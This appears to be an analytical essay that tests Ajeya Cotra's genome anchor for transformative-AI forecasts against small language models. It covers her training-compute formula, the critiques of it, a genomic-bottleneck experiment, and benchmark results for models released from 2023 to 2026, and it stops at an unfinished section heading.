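# Small language models as a test of the genome anchor for transformative AI

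## The genome anchor and the model it describes

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI able to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The genome anchor is the hypothesis that a transformative model could have about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) as one of six ways to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. Cotra was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants to reduce the risks of AI.

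When Cotra wrote, networks of about that size did modest work. One with about 370 million adjustable numbers completed lines of code for users of Microsoft's programming tools. Small language models (here, those with about 0.5 to 8 billion adjustable numbers) have since caught up with some far larger ones in mathematics and code, which makes the hypothesis worth reopening. But the hypothesis assumes more than size, and seeing which of its assumptions a small model could test requires knowing how these models learn and what goes into Cotra's estimate.

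### How a language model learns

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplication and addition. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into units called tokens, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is often a word or part of one.

Training starts from random parameters and a very large body of text. The training program feeds in a passage, and the model gives each possible next token a probability. The program then calculates the prediction error, or loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred, and zero if it gave it a probability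 of one. Next the program calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the loss, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. This procedure is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD ("stochastic" because each step uses a small random sample of the text). A training run repeats it over billions or trillions of tokens.

The model learns grammar and arithmetic to the extent that they help it predict text, without anyone programming them in. Its average loss falls in a fairly regular way as the model and its training data grow, though never to zero, because no one could guess every next word. Researchers use these regularities, called scaling laws, to plan training runs and extrapolate to larger ones.

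This computation is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. In a plain network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. A model with a billion parameters uses about two billion FLOP per token. Training takes around three times as much per token because the program also has to calculate the adjustments, so a common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest well-known language model when Cotra finished her report, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By this rule, its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

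### Six estimates from biology

Cotra wanted to know in what year somebody could afford the computation to train a transformative model. In an interview that Daniel Filan (2021) published as *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined "transformative" more precisely as making the world economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubles in about two and a half years instead of the current twenty-five or so. She thought it would be enough to have a virtual worker that could do any remote job as well and as cheaply as a person. The human brain is the only known system with such abilities, so she used it as her reference point.

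Cotra estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI in several ways. She counted the computation that a single brain performs while it grows up, and all the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. She also estimated how much computation it would take to train a network that runs on about as much computation as a brain. She then weighted these estimates by how plausible she found each method.

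| Hypothesis | What fixes the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | One brain's computation from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome anchor | Brain-scale computation, genome-scale parameter count | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
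| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. All the figures are based on 2020 algorithms. The weights are subjective, and Cotra told Filan that most of the criticism she received was about the weights rather than the numbers inside each hypothesis.

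### The formula

For the genome anchor and the three neural network hypotheses, the estimate comes from one expression:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- **F** is the computation the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in machine learning, illustrates it with reading: people get through three or four words a second, so for a language model one subjective second is however long it needs for three or four words.
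- **H** is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds: how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.
- **P** is the number of parameters.
- **K** and **α** (alpha) describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model. K × P^α is the number of data points, each of them one horizon long.

Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain. Carlsmith reasoned that the brain has up to 10¹⁵ synapses, that each fires about once a second, and that each firing is worth between one and ten FLOP. Cotra multiplied his estimate by about a hundred because engineers usually do worse than natural selection, as with cameras and eyes. She then divided by ten because a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does.

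In her interview with Filan, Cotra explained the horizon by asking what counts as one data point. For a language model it is a single word, since the model gets feedback on every word it predicts. For a program that learns the strategy game StarCraft from wins and losses, it may be a ten-minute match. A student who works on a mathematics problem for an hour before checking the answer gets one data point from that hour. An animal under natural selection gets one in its lifetime, based on whether it reproduces.

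Cotra based the genome anchor on that last case. She assumed a horizon of between 1 and 32 subjective years, about 5 on average, because she thought a transformative model would need some ability that evolution had selected for over generations. Her main candidate was the ability to learn new things quickly. This assumption accounts for a large part of the estimated training compute. Five years at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single data point would take about five times as much compute as training GPT-3.

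The genome anchor bases the parameter count P on the size of the human genome. Each base pair in DNA takes one of four values, which is two bits, so four base pairs make a byte. The human genome is about 750 megabytes, and Cotra equated one byte with one parameter. She allowed for an error of about three orders of magnitude in either direction, a range that includes every small language model and GPT-3.

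In a worked example elsewhere in the report, she used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. An exponent of 0.8 means that a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as many data points. With these values, 750 million parameters require about 2 × 10¹⁰ data points, and the whole product is about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. That is ten times her published median, which she calculated from probability distributions over the inputs rather than from a single multiplication. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties here.

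Later work on the formula gives it partial support. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* found that in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the computation required rises as a power of model size, with a similar exponent, but the multiplier varied a great deal between environments. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* goes further and finds it "quite hard" to derive training computation from horizon lengths, though the idea may still be useful qualitatively. This is a particular problem for the genome anchor, which uses the longest horizons of any hypothesis built on the formula.

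### What the small parameter count changes

The neural network hypotheses use the same F but give a very different P. Ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. Cotra thought a model would have to make between one forward pass every ten seconds and ten passes a second to keep pace with a person. She pointed out that synapses fire about that often, that people speak two or three words a second, and that fast reactions take a tenth of a second. An ordinary network running on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

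The genome anchor assumes 400,000 times fewer parameters than the long-horizon neural network hypothesis. With an exponent of 0.8 in the formula, that difference cuts the number of data points about 30,000-fold. This is why the anchor's estimate of training computation is so much lower, although both require years of experience per data point. Despite having fewer parameters, the model would still use as much computation to run as a brain.

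Cotra's argument that so few parameters could be enough starts from the idea that natural selection searched over genomes rather than directly over possible brains. A genome is far too small to list the strength of every synapse. It holds something more like instructions for growing a brain that can then learn. If evolution could reach human intelligence by searching the small space of genomes, perhaps researchers can too.

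She told Filan that the genome anchor lies halfway between the lifetime and evolution anchors. On the lifetime anchor, researchers can more or less write down the procedure by which a baby's brain develops and learns. On the evolution anchor, they have to repeat all of evolution's work to find that procedure. On the genome anchor, they can search for it in a space the size of the genome with the efficiency of ordinary machine learning. Epoch AI adds that the analogy with evolution only makes sense with a long horizon, because evidence about a genome's fitness is so sparse, and that this is why there is only one genome anchor but three neural network anchors.

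Cotra told Filan that she had two designs in mind for the resulting system, both "kind of weird". One is a single model with very few parameters that uses an enormous amount of computation. Filan said he did not really see how that could work. In the other, a small model produces a large one, much as a genome produces a brain. Filan compared this to HyperNEAT, a technique in which a small network takes the positions of two neurons in a large network and returns the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair of neurons sets all the connections in the large network, so a few parameters determine many. Filan said that HyperNEAT almost definitely does not work, though it is one of his favourite ideas in machine learning.

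### Two readings of the hypothesis

All of this treats the genome anchor as a claim about architecture, namely that researchers starting in 2020 could design a transformative model with only about 750 million parameters within two to five years. Cotra was "quite skeptical" of this claim. Such a model would perform millions of operations per parameter, compared with at most a hundred in ordinary networks, and there was little evidence that SGD or a similar method could find good solutions among models of this kind.

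Cotra found another reading more plausible, in which the genome is a clue about data. An ordinary network of the usual enormous size would get quick feedback on most of what it has to learn, as it does when predicting the next word, but perhaps not on all of it. Her example is an agent that has to control a complicated body and also discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Moving the body is a hard skill with immediate feedback. "Keep going left" has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but it is so simple that a few examples would teach it. If N data points have a horizon of one step and M have a horizon of 10,000, the effective horizon of the whole problem is (N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M), which stays short as long as M is small enough.

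The size of the genome suggests how much a transformative model has to learn from long-horizon data, since whatever evolution selected for over our ancestors' whole lifetimes had to fit into 750 megabytes. On this reading, the 750 million parameters are a "hard core" of long-horizon behaviour inside a much larger network. With the values used above, only about one data point in 30,000 would need a long horizon, but those few would still account for nearly all the training compute because each lasts for years.

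The two readings have the same formula and median and are easy to confuse, but only the architecture reading implies how large a transformative model has to be, which is the point that matters most for small language models. Someone who accepts the data reading can expect a transformative model to have 10¹⁴ parameters, and would not be surprised if no model with a billion parameters ever came close to being transformative.

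Even the data reading left Cotra "somewhat skeptical on net". She argued that if the genome were the right guide, training models to learn new skills should have been cheap, and researchers should already have had more success with it. She did not think the genome was a better basis than others for guessing the share of long-horizon data. The 10% she gave the hypothesis rests mostly on the data reading. When she explained to Filan a year later why she had given the anchor less weight, she returned to the architecture, saying "we don't make models like that".

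### Later verdicts on the framework

The combined forecast gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI and roughly a 15% chance by 2036, as Cotra recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Reviewers have mostly argued about those dates.

Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2022, discusses the genome more fully than any other review considered here. Alexander found the idea "in a lot of ways even crazier" than adding up the computation of evolution. He pointed out that a Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times the size of ours, and that much of the human genome concerns kidneys and other organs. He also argued that researchers, unlike evolution, don't have time to let each candidate genome grow into a brain before testing it.

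These objections are not equally strong. The plant shows that genome size is a poor guide to what an organism can do, but Cotra's argument requires only that the human genome was large enough for the human brain. The point about kidneys is right, and Cotra concedes in a footnote that a careful version would count only the part of the genome relevant to the brain. But counting only that part would lower the parameter count, which if anything would make the hypothesis bolder. The formula already accounts for the unfolding by using a horizon measured in years. That objection still applies to calendar time, and Cotra accepted that a model with such a long horizon would have to run thousands of times faster than a person for its training to finish at all.

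Others criticized the method. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and objected to averaging frameworks that contradict one another, as he summarizes in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. He argued that if the frameworks all measure the same quantity, one should look for the value most consistent with all of them. He preferred a single model with two levels of training, one for learning within a lifetime and one for evolution's search over designs. Readers answered that the anchors are rival hypotheses, at most one of which describes the first transformative model, so they need not be consistent. That seems to describe Cotra's approach better. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, granted most of the weaknesses that critics had found but defended the exercise as a way to set limits in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

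By February 2026 Alexander thought the forecast had failed. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he called a date in the 2050s no longer plausible and attributed the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and assumed gains of about 30% a year, but the true figure for leading models was nearer 200%. Computation itself also grew faster than she had expected, so effective computation rose 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. He argued that the choice of anchors made little difference, because the extreme ones cancel out and the forecast barely changes if only the medium-horizon network is kept.

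Alexander also wrote that the hypothesis with a horizon of seconds is now "ruled out", because AI systems already complete tasks that take people hours. This confuses Cotra's H, which is how much experience each data point requires in training, with the length of task a trained model can complete, which is what the evaluation group METR measured in the work he cites. A model that learned mainly from short-horizon data and could then do long tasks would support her short-horizon hypothesis.

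One reply to the 2026 review rejected its generous verdict on the method. It argued that averaging several guesses helps only if whoever makes them understands the subject, and took an evolution estimate that consists almost entirely of nematode worms as a sign that they did not. The reply also attributed much of the recent speed-up to models that compute for longer before they answer. It counted this as one of the new methods that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had warned would overtake any forecast of this kind. Alexander had considered the same development and judged it too small to count as a new paradigm.

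The genome anchor plays no part in this later dispute. In his 2026 review, Alexander refers to five anchors, though Cotra had six, and never mentions the genome. That omission is understandable in an argument about dates. The genome anchor has only a tenth of the weight, and its median is within a factor of ten of the medium-horizon network's, so keeping or dropping it hardly changes the forecast. For the same reason, the forecast's failure is very weak evidence about the anchor. Cotra could be wrong by twenty years because algorithms improved faster than she assumed, and 750 million parameters could still be enough or far too few.

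## What a billion-parameter model can and cannot test

The figure of 750 million parameters depends on how many bits of DNA count as one parameter. The genome's 3 × 10⁹ base pairs hold 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 million bytes. For simplicity, Cotra counted one parameter per byte and did not consider how to adjust that count, but nothing in biology fixes the rate at eight bits per parameter.

Computing has no fixed number of bits per parameter either. Developers commonly train language models with 16 bits per parameter, then often round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits so the model fits on a cheaper machine. A few experimental models use about one bit. The genome's size in parameters depends on which number is chosen.

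| Bits per parameter | Parameters that fit into 6 × 10⁹ bits |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.375 billion |
| 8 | 0.75 billion |
| 4 | 1.5 billion |
| 1 | 6 billion |

The model sizes these rates imply cover most of the range of small language models. The fairest rate would be based on how much information a parameter holds, which experiments put at a few bits, rather than how much disk space it takes up. A model with two or three billion parameters is therefore at least as good a match for the genome as one with 750 million.

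### Total and active parameters

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and developers often advertise the smaller number. The total is the right count for the genome anchor, because the anchor concerns how much information it takes to specify a model, and training had to find a value even for parameters that are idle for most tokens. Similarly, a gene that only liver cells use still counts toward the genome's size.

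In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4, a family of downloadable models, lists one with 128 experts. It uses eight of them for each token, plus another expert that is always on. The model has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. It would be a small model by its active count, but its total is 34 times Cotra's figure for the genome.

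The idle parameters appear to matter a great deal. Gemma 4 E4B, from the same family, does roughly as much computation per token as the mixture-of-experts model but has only 8 billion parameters in total. It scored 42.5% on the 2026 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, while the mixture-of-experts model scored 88.3%. The two may also have been trained differently, so the extra parameters need not explain the whole gap. Still, leaving the 21 billion idle parameters out of the count would be hard to justify.

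Large embedding tables raise the same problem. An embedding table holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the rows it needs. The smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters but 5.1 billion with its embeddings. Most of the difference comes from a table that gives every layer its own short row for every token. From the dimensions in jianyuh (2026), in *Gemma 4*, this table has 262,144 tokens × 256 numbers × 35 layers, or 2.35 billion parameters. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains in *per layer embeddings* that the table lets the model draw on more information about each token with less computation than an ordinary network of the same total size. That helps on a phone, but the information is still in the model, so E2B counts here as a five-billion-parameter model.

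Both designs also differ from the kind of model the anchor describes. Cotra noted in 2020 that the ratio of computation to parameters can be high, as in Deep Blue, a chess computer that combined some learned parameters for judging positions with an enormous amount of search, or low, as in GShard, an early mixture-of-experts model. The Gemma mixture-of-experts model performs about 0.3 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with two in a plain network and millions in the anchor.

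### The computation gap

A dense network uses all its parameters for every token, so one with 750 million parameters uses about 1.5 × 10⁹ FLOP per token. At ten tokens a second, the fastest pace Cotra thought a transformative model would need, it would use 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP a second. The genome anchor is based on an assumed 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, nearly 700,000 times as much.

The difference in training compute is even larger. Suppose a developer trains this model on 10 trillion tokens, over thirty times as many as GPT-3 saw. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the run takes 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventh of what GPT-3 took. The anchor's median is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

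| | Dense small model | Genome anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.5 × 10⁸ | 7.5 × 10⁸ |
| FLOP per second of use | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁶ |
| FLOP per parameter per second | 20 | 1.3 × 10⁷ |
| Data points in training | 10¹³ | about 2 × 10⁹ |
| Experience per data point | a fraction of a second | about 5 years |
| Training FLOP | 4.5 × 10²² | 3 × 10³³ |

The small model trains on about 5,000 times as many data points as the anchor's 2 × 10⁹, because every token counts as one, though a very short one. The anchor's figure is implied by its median and is a tenth of what the values in Cotra's worked example give.

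The anchor's training figure is for 2020 algorithms, so better methods may have closed part of the gap. Alexander gave a rate for leading models at which the requirement falls threefold every year. If that rate has held, six years of progress would have divided the requirement by about 700. Even then, the small model's training run would be too small by a factor of about 90 million.

An ordinary small model matches the genome anchor in parameter count but in almost nothing else. It is more like a small version of Cotra's short-horizon neural network. If such a model became transformative, it would confirm that a genome's worth of parameters is enough, but it would also show that brain-scale computation and years of experience per data point are unnecessary. The anchor's estimate of training compute would then be too high by more than ten orders of magnitude.

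Letting a model reason at length before it answers only slightly narrows the gap in computation used to run the models. Our 750-million-parameter model uses about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to produce a chain of thought of 100,000 tokens, which the anchor's model would use in 0.015 seconds. Referring back to so much earlier text could multiply that figure several times, but the gap would remain huge. Passing data through the same layers repeatedly, as looped models do, is a more direct way to raise the computation per parameter.

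### Whether such weights exist, and whether training can find them

The architecture reading claims that some setting of about 750 million parameters yields a transformative model, and that researchers can find that setting with a practical amount of data and computation. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. A capable small model supports the first claim however its developers made it, but it supports the second only to the extent that they did not depend on something much larger, such as a big model whose outputs the small one learned to imitate.

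Cotra's doubts were mainly about the second claim. Even if researchers had a design in which the right 750 million numbers produced a transformative model, training might take a less direct path to those numbers than in ordinary networks. It might also have to run for much longer, or be unable to use gradients, which SGD uses to determine which way to move each parameter. Any of these would make data requirements grow faster with model size than they do in her formula.

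A very small-scale neuroscience experiment bears on both claims. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the mismatch between the capacity of genomes and the complexity of brain wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its genome could list every connection among them many times over. The human cortex has about 10¹⁰ neurons, and listing their connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, five to six orders of magnitude more than the human genome holds.

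In the experiment, a small "genomic" network imitated the genome's wiring rules by generating a larger network, connection by connection, as in HyperNEAT. The large network had about 600,000 parameters and classified handwritten digits with 98% accuracy after ordinary training. A genomic network with about 2,000 parameters produced a version that scored 94% before any training of its own. With more than thousandfold compression, the score was still 79%. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the small network had captured more than the overall distribution of their values.

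Filan's verdict on HyperNEAT was therefore too harsh, at least for handwritten digits. But a 322-fold compression is far from the hundred-thousandfold or more that a human genome would need, and the training procedure helped achieve it. Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network on the task for a few steps, fitted the small network to the resulting weights, used it to regenerate the large network, and repeated the cycle. The search therefore ran partly through the large space of possible networks. The result is good evidence that compact descriptions exist, but weaker evidence that a search confined to the small space would find them. The anchor's savings in data come from confining the search in this way.

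The experiment also shows why the failure of an ordinary small model proves little. The anchor's 750 million parameters would correspond to the 2,000 in the genomic network, not to the 600,000 in the network it generated. A language model with 750 million parameters has to perform its tasks with those parameters directly, so it could fail even if 750 million were plenty for generating a much larger network that succeeds.

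### Why success counts for more than failure

One transformative model with a billion parameters would prove that such models are possible, but a weak one shows only that a particular team's design and training run did not produce a transformative model. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that a transformative model of this size is possible, and thinks that, if it is, current methods had a one in four chance of finding one by now. Finding one would have raised the 20% to 100%, while not finding one lowers it to about 16%.

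No small model has had that kind of success, so the evidence comes from test scores, which are less decisive. A high score in competition mathematics shows that a billion parameters are enough for that skill. It supports the anchor only to the extent that the score would have been surprising if transformative models needed far more parameters, and someone could reasonably think that competition mathematics takes far fewer parameters than running a company.

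Cotra's error range further weakens the evidence from failures. It extends three orders of magnitude either side of 750 million parameters, from 750,000 to 750 billion. She based this width on her uncertainty about how large a transformative model would be compared with the brain, not on anything about the genome. A model with 8 billion parameters is only one order of magnitude above the centre. If the probability were spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, about a third of it would lie above 8 billion. Even proof that no model of that size could ever be transformative would not rule out that third.

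I would not count this width in the hypothesis's favour, though.

A transformative model with 700 billion parameters would fall inside the range, though it would be far from genome-sized. A range that fits almost any outcome predicts very little, so it is more useful to test the claim at its centre, that a transformative model needs a few billion parameters at most.

None of this is evidence for or against the data reading, which allows the transformative model to be enormous. Such evidence would have to come from how the largest models learn long tasks.

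### A learner and what it has learned

A more basic objection is that a genome is the wrong thing to compare with a trained language model's weights. A genome encodes a learner. A newborn has the whole genome but cannot speak, and what an adult knows comes from decades of experience, stored largely in the brain's synapses. A trained model's weights hold whatever general methods it has for solving problems, along with its vocabulary, its grammar and facts such as the capital of Mongolia.

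One early reader of Cotra's report argued on these grounds that a model's parameters correspond to synapses and a single training run to a lifetime. The genome would then correspond to the network's design and the settings researchers choose before training. *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* draws a similar parallel: the genome specifies an adult brain indirectly, much as a training algorithm helps specify a trained network. The reader guessed that finding good settings would take between 10 and 100 full training runs, so the total compute would be only one or two orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor.

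This seems the better analogy for ordinary language models. It also means that we can infer little about the size of a model from the size of the genome, because the code that defines and trains a language model already takes up far less than the genome's 750 megabytes. The anchor's parameter count makes sense only for an unusual kind of model, whose fixed weights act as the genome and whose changing internal state holds what it learns over a lifetime. The same reader doubted that this could work, because the internal state of the networks he had in mind usually holds less information than their weights. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, do keep a growing record of the text they are processing, but it normally disappears when the session ends.

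The objection makes a small model's successes more impressive, because its parameters have to hold both the learner and what it has learned. It also makes some of the model's failures less important. If a model cannot name a minor politician, no genome contains that name either, and the model could look it up.

How much knowledge can be removed without damaging the learner is an open question. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has speculated that a "cognitive core" for intelligence might need only around a billion parameters, according to the interview summary in Web Directions' *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi doubted that there is a single such core, arguing that an equally clever version of himself who knew far less would in practice be "kind of dumb". Karpathy's number is close to the figure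 for the genome, but it is a guess about language models and doesn't independently support the biological argument.

If the genome encodes a learner, the most relevant test is how well a small model learns something new. Cotra argued that such learning should already have been cheap, using the example of mice, whose genomes are about the same size as ours. She imagined a model that runs on a tenth of a mouse brain's computation and learns new video games as well as a person does. Training an ordinary network of that size to do this would have cost about $200 million in 2020. With only a genome's worth of parameters and one hour-long data point per parameter, it would have cost about $2.25 million. Many laboratories could have afforded that, but none had such a model.

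### Results that would count for and against

These results would support the claim that a genome's worth of parameters is enough, with the strongest first:

- A model with at most a few billion parameters in total does most remote jobs as well as a person, using reference works and software as a person would.
- Small models learn unfamiliar skills from a few examples about as well as frontier models, the most capable of their time.
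- Scores on reasoning problems written after training keep rising while the total parameter count stays fixed.
- Spending far more computation per parameter keeps improving a small model, without an early plateau.

These would count against it:

- Small models stop improving despite more data, better teachers and more computation, while larger models with the same advantages continue to improve.
- They remain far behind at learning new tasks and at long pieces of work, even when they can look up any fact they need.
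- Removing stored knowledge from a model damages its reasoning as well, so that a compact learner cannot do without a large store of facts.

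## What small models have scored since 2023

Two tests have stayed in use long enough to track small models across three years. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. MMLU-Pro covers more subjects, from law to engineering, and has up to ten options per question, so guessing scores little more than 10%.

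In the table below, "D" marks a developer's own score, "I" marks a score from an independent tester, and "M" marks a score from a compilation by Epoch AI, which drew mostly on the testing company Artificial Analysis but sometimes on developers. The independent scores for 2026 also come from Artificial Analysis, as listed in OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-2B*. The developers' scores come from Qwen, Google DeepMind and OpenBMB.

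| Release | Model (developer) | Total parameters, billions | GPQA-Diamond, % | MMLU-Pro, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2023 | Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 7.2 | 18 M | 25 M |
| Apr 2024 | Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 8.0 | 30 M | 41 M |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 8.0 | 26 M | 48 M |
| Mar 2025 | EXAONE Deep 7.8B (LG) | 7.8 | 62.6 M | – |
| Apr 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B (Alibaba) | 1.7 | 40.1 D | 56.5 D |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (DeepSeek) | 8.2 | 61 M | 74 M |
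| Mid-2025 | Qwen3-4B-2507 (Alibaba) | 4 | 65.8 D | 74.0 D |
| Aug 2025 | Hunyuan 4B (Tencent) | 4.2 | 61.1 M | 51.9 M |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5-0.8B (Alibaba) | 0.8 | 11.9 D | 42.3 D |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5-2B (Alibaba) | 2 | 45.6 I | 66.5 D |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5-4B (Alibaba) | 4.6 | 77.1 I | 79.1 D |
| Apr 2026 | Gemma 4 E2B (Google) | 5.1 | 43.3 I | 60.0 D |
| Apr 2026 | Gemma 4 E4B (Google) | 8.0 | 57.6 I | 69.4 D |
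| Sep 2026 | MiniCPM5-2B (OpenBMB) | 2.5 | 70.2 I | 70.8 D |

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved from 25% to 74% on MMLU-Pro in twenty months, and models half that size have since scored higher. None of the 2023 and 2024 models in the table did clearly better than guessing on GPQA-Diamond.

Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model closest to Cotra's 750 million parameters, does much worse. It scores below chance on GPQA-Diamond, probably because it often fails to reach a readable answer. On MMLU-Pro it scores 42%, which is well above chance but about the same as Llama 3 8B's score in 2024. Models start to score high on both tests at around 2.5 billion parameters. A model that size is still about the size of the genome if each parameter is stored in two or three bits.

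Some of the rise comes from models writing out a long chain of thought before they answer, which only the models in the table from 2025 onwards do. Qwen tested several of its models with and without this reasoning. It raised Qwen3-1.7B from 40.2% to 56.5% on MMLU-Pro, and Qwen3.5-2B from 55.3% to 66.5%. Even without it, Qwen3.5-2B beat Llama 3 8B by 14 points with a quarter of the parameters, so the weights have improved too.

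When others repeat developers' tests, they mostly get similar scores. Artificial Analysis came within a point of Google's GPQA-Diamond figures for both small Gemma models, but its score for Qwen3.5-2B was six points below Alibaba's. When OpenBMB ran MMLU-Pro on its competitors' models, the scores were one to four points lower than their developers had reported. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little. Leaked test questions could distort the scores much more, and repeating a test doesn't correct for them.

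### MiniCPM5-2B

The strongest evidence for the anchor's parameter count is MiniCPM5-2B, a plain dense model with 2.5 billion parameters. OpenBMB, an open-source group with ties to Tsinghua University, released it in September 2026. After the model's general training, OpenBMB trained 16 specialist models for fields such as mathematics, code and office work, then taught the released model to imitate them.

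OpenBMB reports that its MiniCPM5-2B scores 86.5% on the 2026 AIME problems, close to the 88.3% of Gemma 4's mixture-of-experts model, which is ten times as large. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects, MiniCPM5-2B solves 46.4% of the problems, while Gemma 4 E4B solves 15%. But Qwen3.5-4B solves twice as many problems as MiniCPM5-2B on the harder SWE-bench Pro and three times as many on Terminal-Bench, where a model works through a computer's command line.

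Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the model independently and gave it 15 points on version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of many tests. That was the highest score of any downloadable model with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and it matched the estimated score of Qwen3.5-9B, which is about four times as large. The model had scored 23 on version 4.1.1. The drop came entirely from a change in the tests and their weights, so scores can be compared only within one version.

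GDPval-AA is the part of the index closest to Cotra's virtual worker. It consists of tasks from real jobs and sets the human baseline at 1,000 points. MiniCPM5-2B scores 831, and Gemma 4 E4B scores 178. If the points work like chess ratings, MiniCPM5-2B's gap of 169 means that its work would beat the human baseline in about one comparison in four. That is a strong result for a model with 2.5 billion parameters, but a job involves much more than completing separate tasks. MiniCPM5-2B was much weaker on factual questions. It attempted only 29% of them and answered 8% of the full set correctly.

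### Larger models that small ones have matched

People often illustrate the progress of small models by comparing one with an older model many times its size. The last column of the table below shows the delay divided by the number of times the larger model's size must be halved to reach the smaller one's. The delays for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models are ranges because they allow for any release date between January and early September 2026.

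| Small model | Older, larger model | Scores, small and large | Size ratio | Delay, months | Months per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM 2.4B | Mistral 7B | "comparable or even superior" | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | GPQA-Diamond 61 and 62; MMLU-Pro 74 and 74 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 3 27B | MMLU-Pro 69.4 and 67.6 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
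| Qwen3.5-4B | GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Pro 79.1 and 80.8 | about 25 | 5–13 | 1–3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llama 3 8B | MMLU-Pro 42 and 41 | 10 | 20–29 | 6–9 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | Qwen2.5 32B | MMLU-Pro 71 and 70 | 13 | 24 | 6 |

The fastest rates partly reflect which models were compared. GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, is a mixture-of-experts model, which inflates the ratio of total sizes. Its sister model with 20 billion parameters scores only six points lower, according to Qwen. Both DeepSeek models were distilled from versions of the company's much larger R1, and the newer one was distilled from a better version. The two pairs whose models were released about two years apart are stronger evidence, and they suggest that the size needed for a given MMLU-Pro score halves every six to nine months.

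A small model can also match a large one on one test without being a general substitute for it. Gemma 4 E2B equals Gemma 3 27B on GPQA-Diamond but trails it by almost eight points on MMLU-Pro. Hunyuan 4B comes within a point of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond but is 22 points behind on MMLU-Pro.

The table omits a comparison of Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 on GPQA-Diamond because both models scored close to what guessing would earn, so the test was too hard to show whether they are equally capable. Epoch AI's compilation gives Llama 3 8B 30% and GPT-4 31%, but with 198 questions, chance alone moves a score by about three points either way. Treating the two as equal would imply a 225-fold reduction in parameters in ten months, based on the compilation's figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, which OpenAI has never confirmed.

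### Capability density

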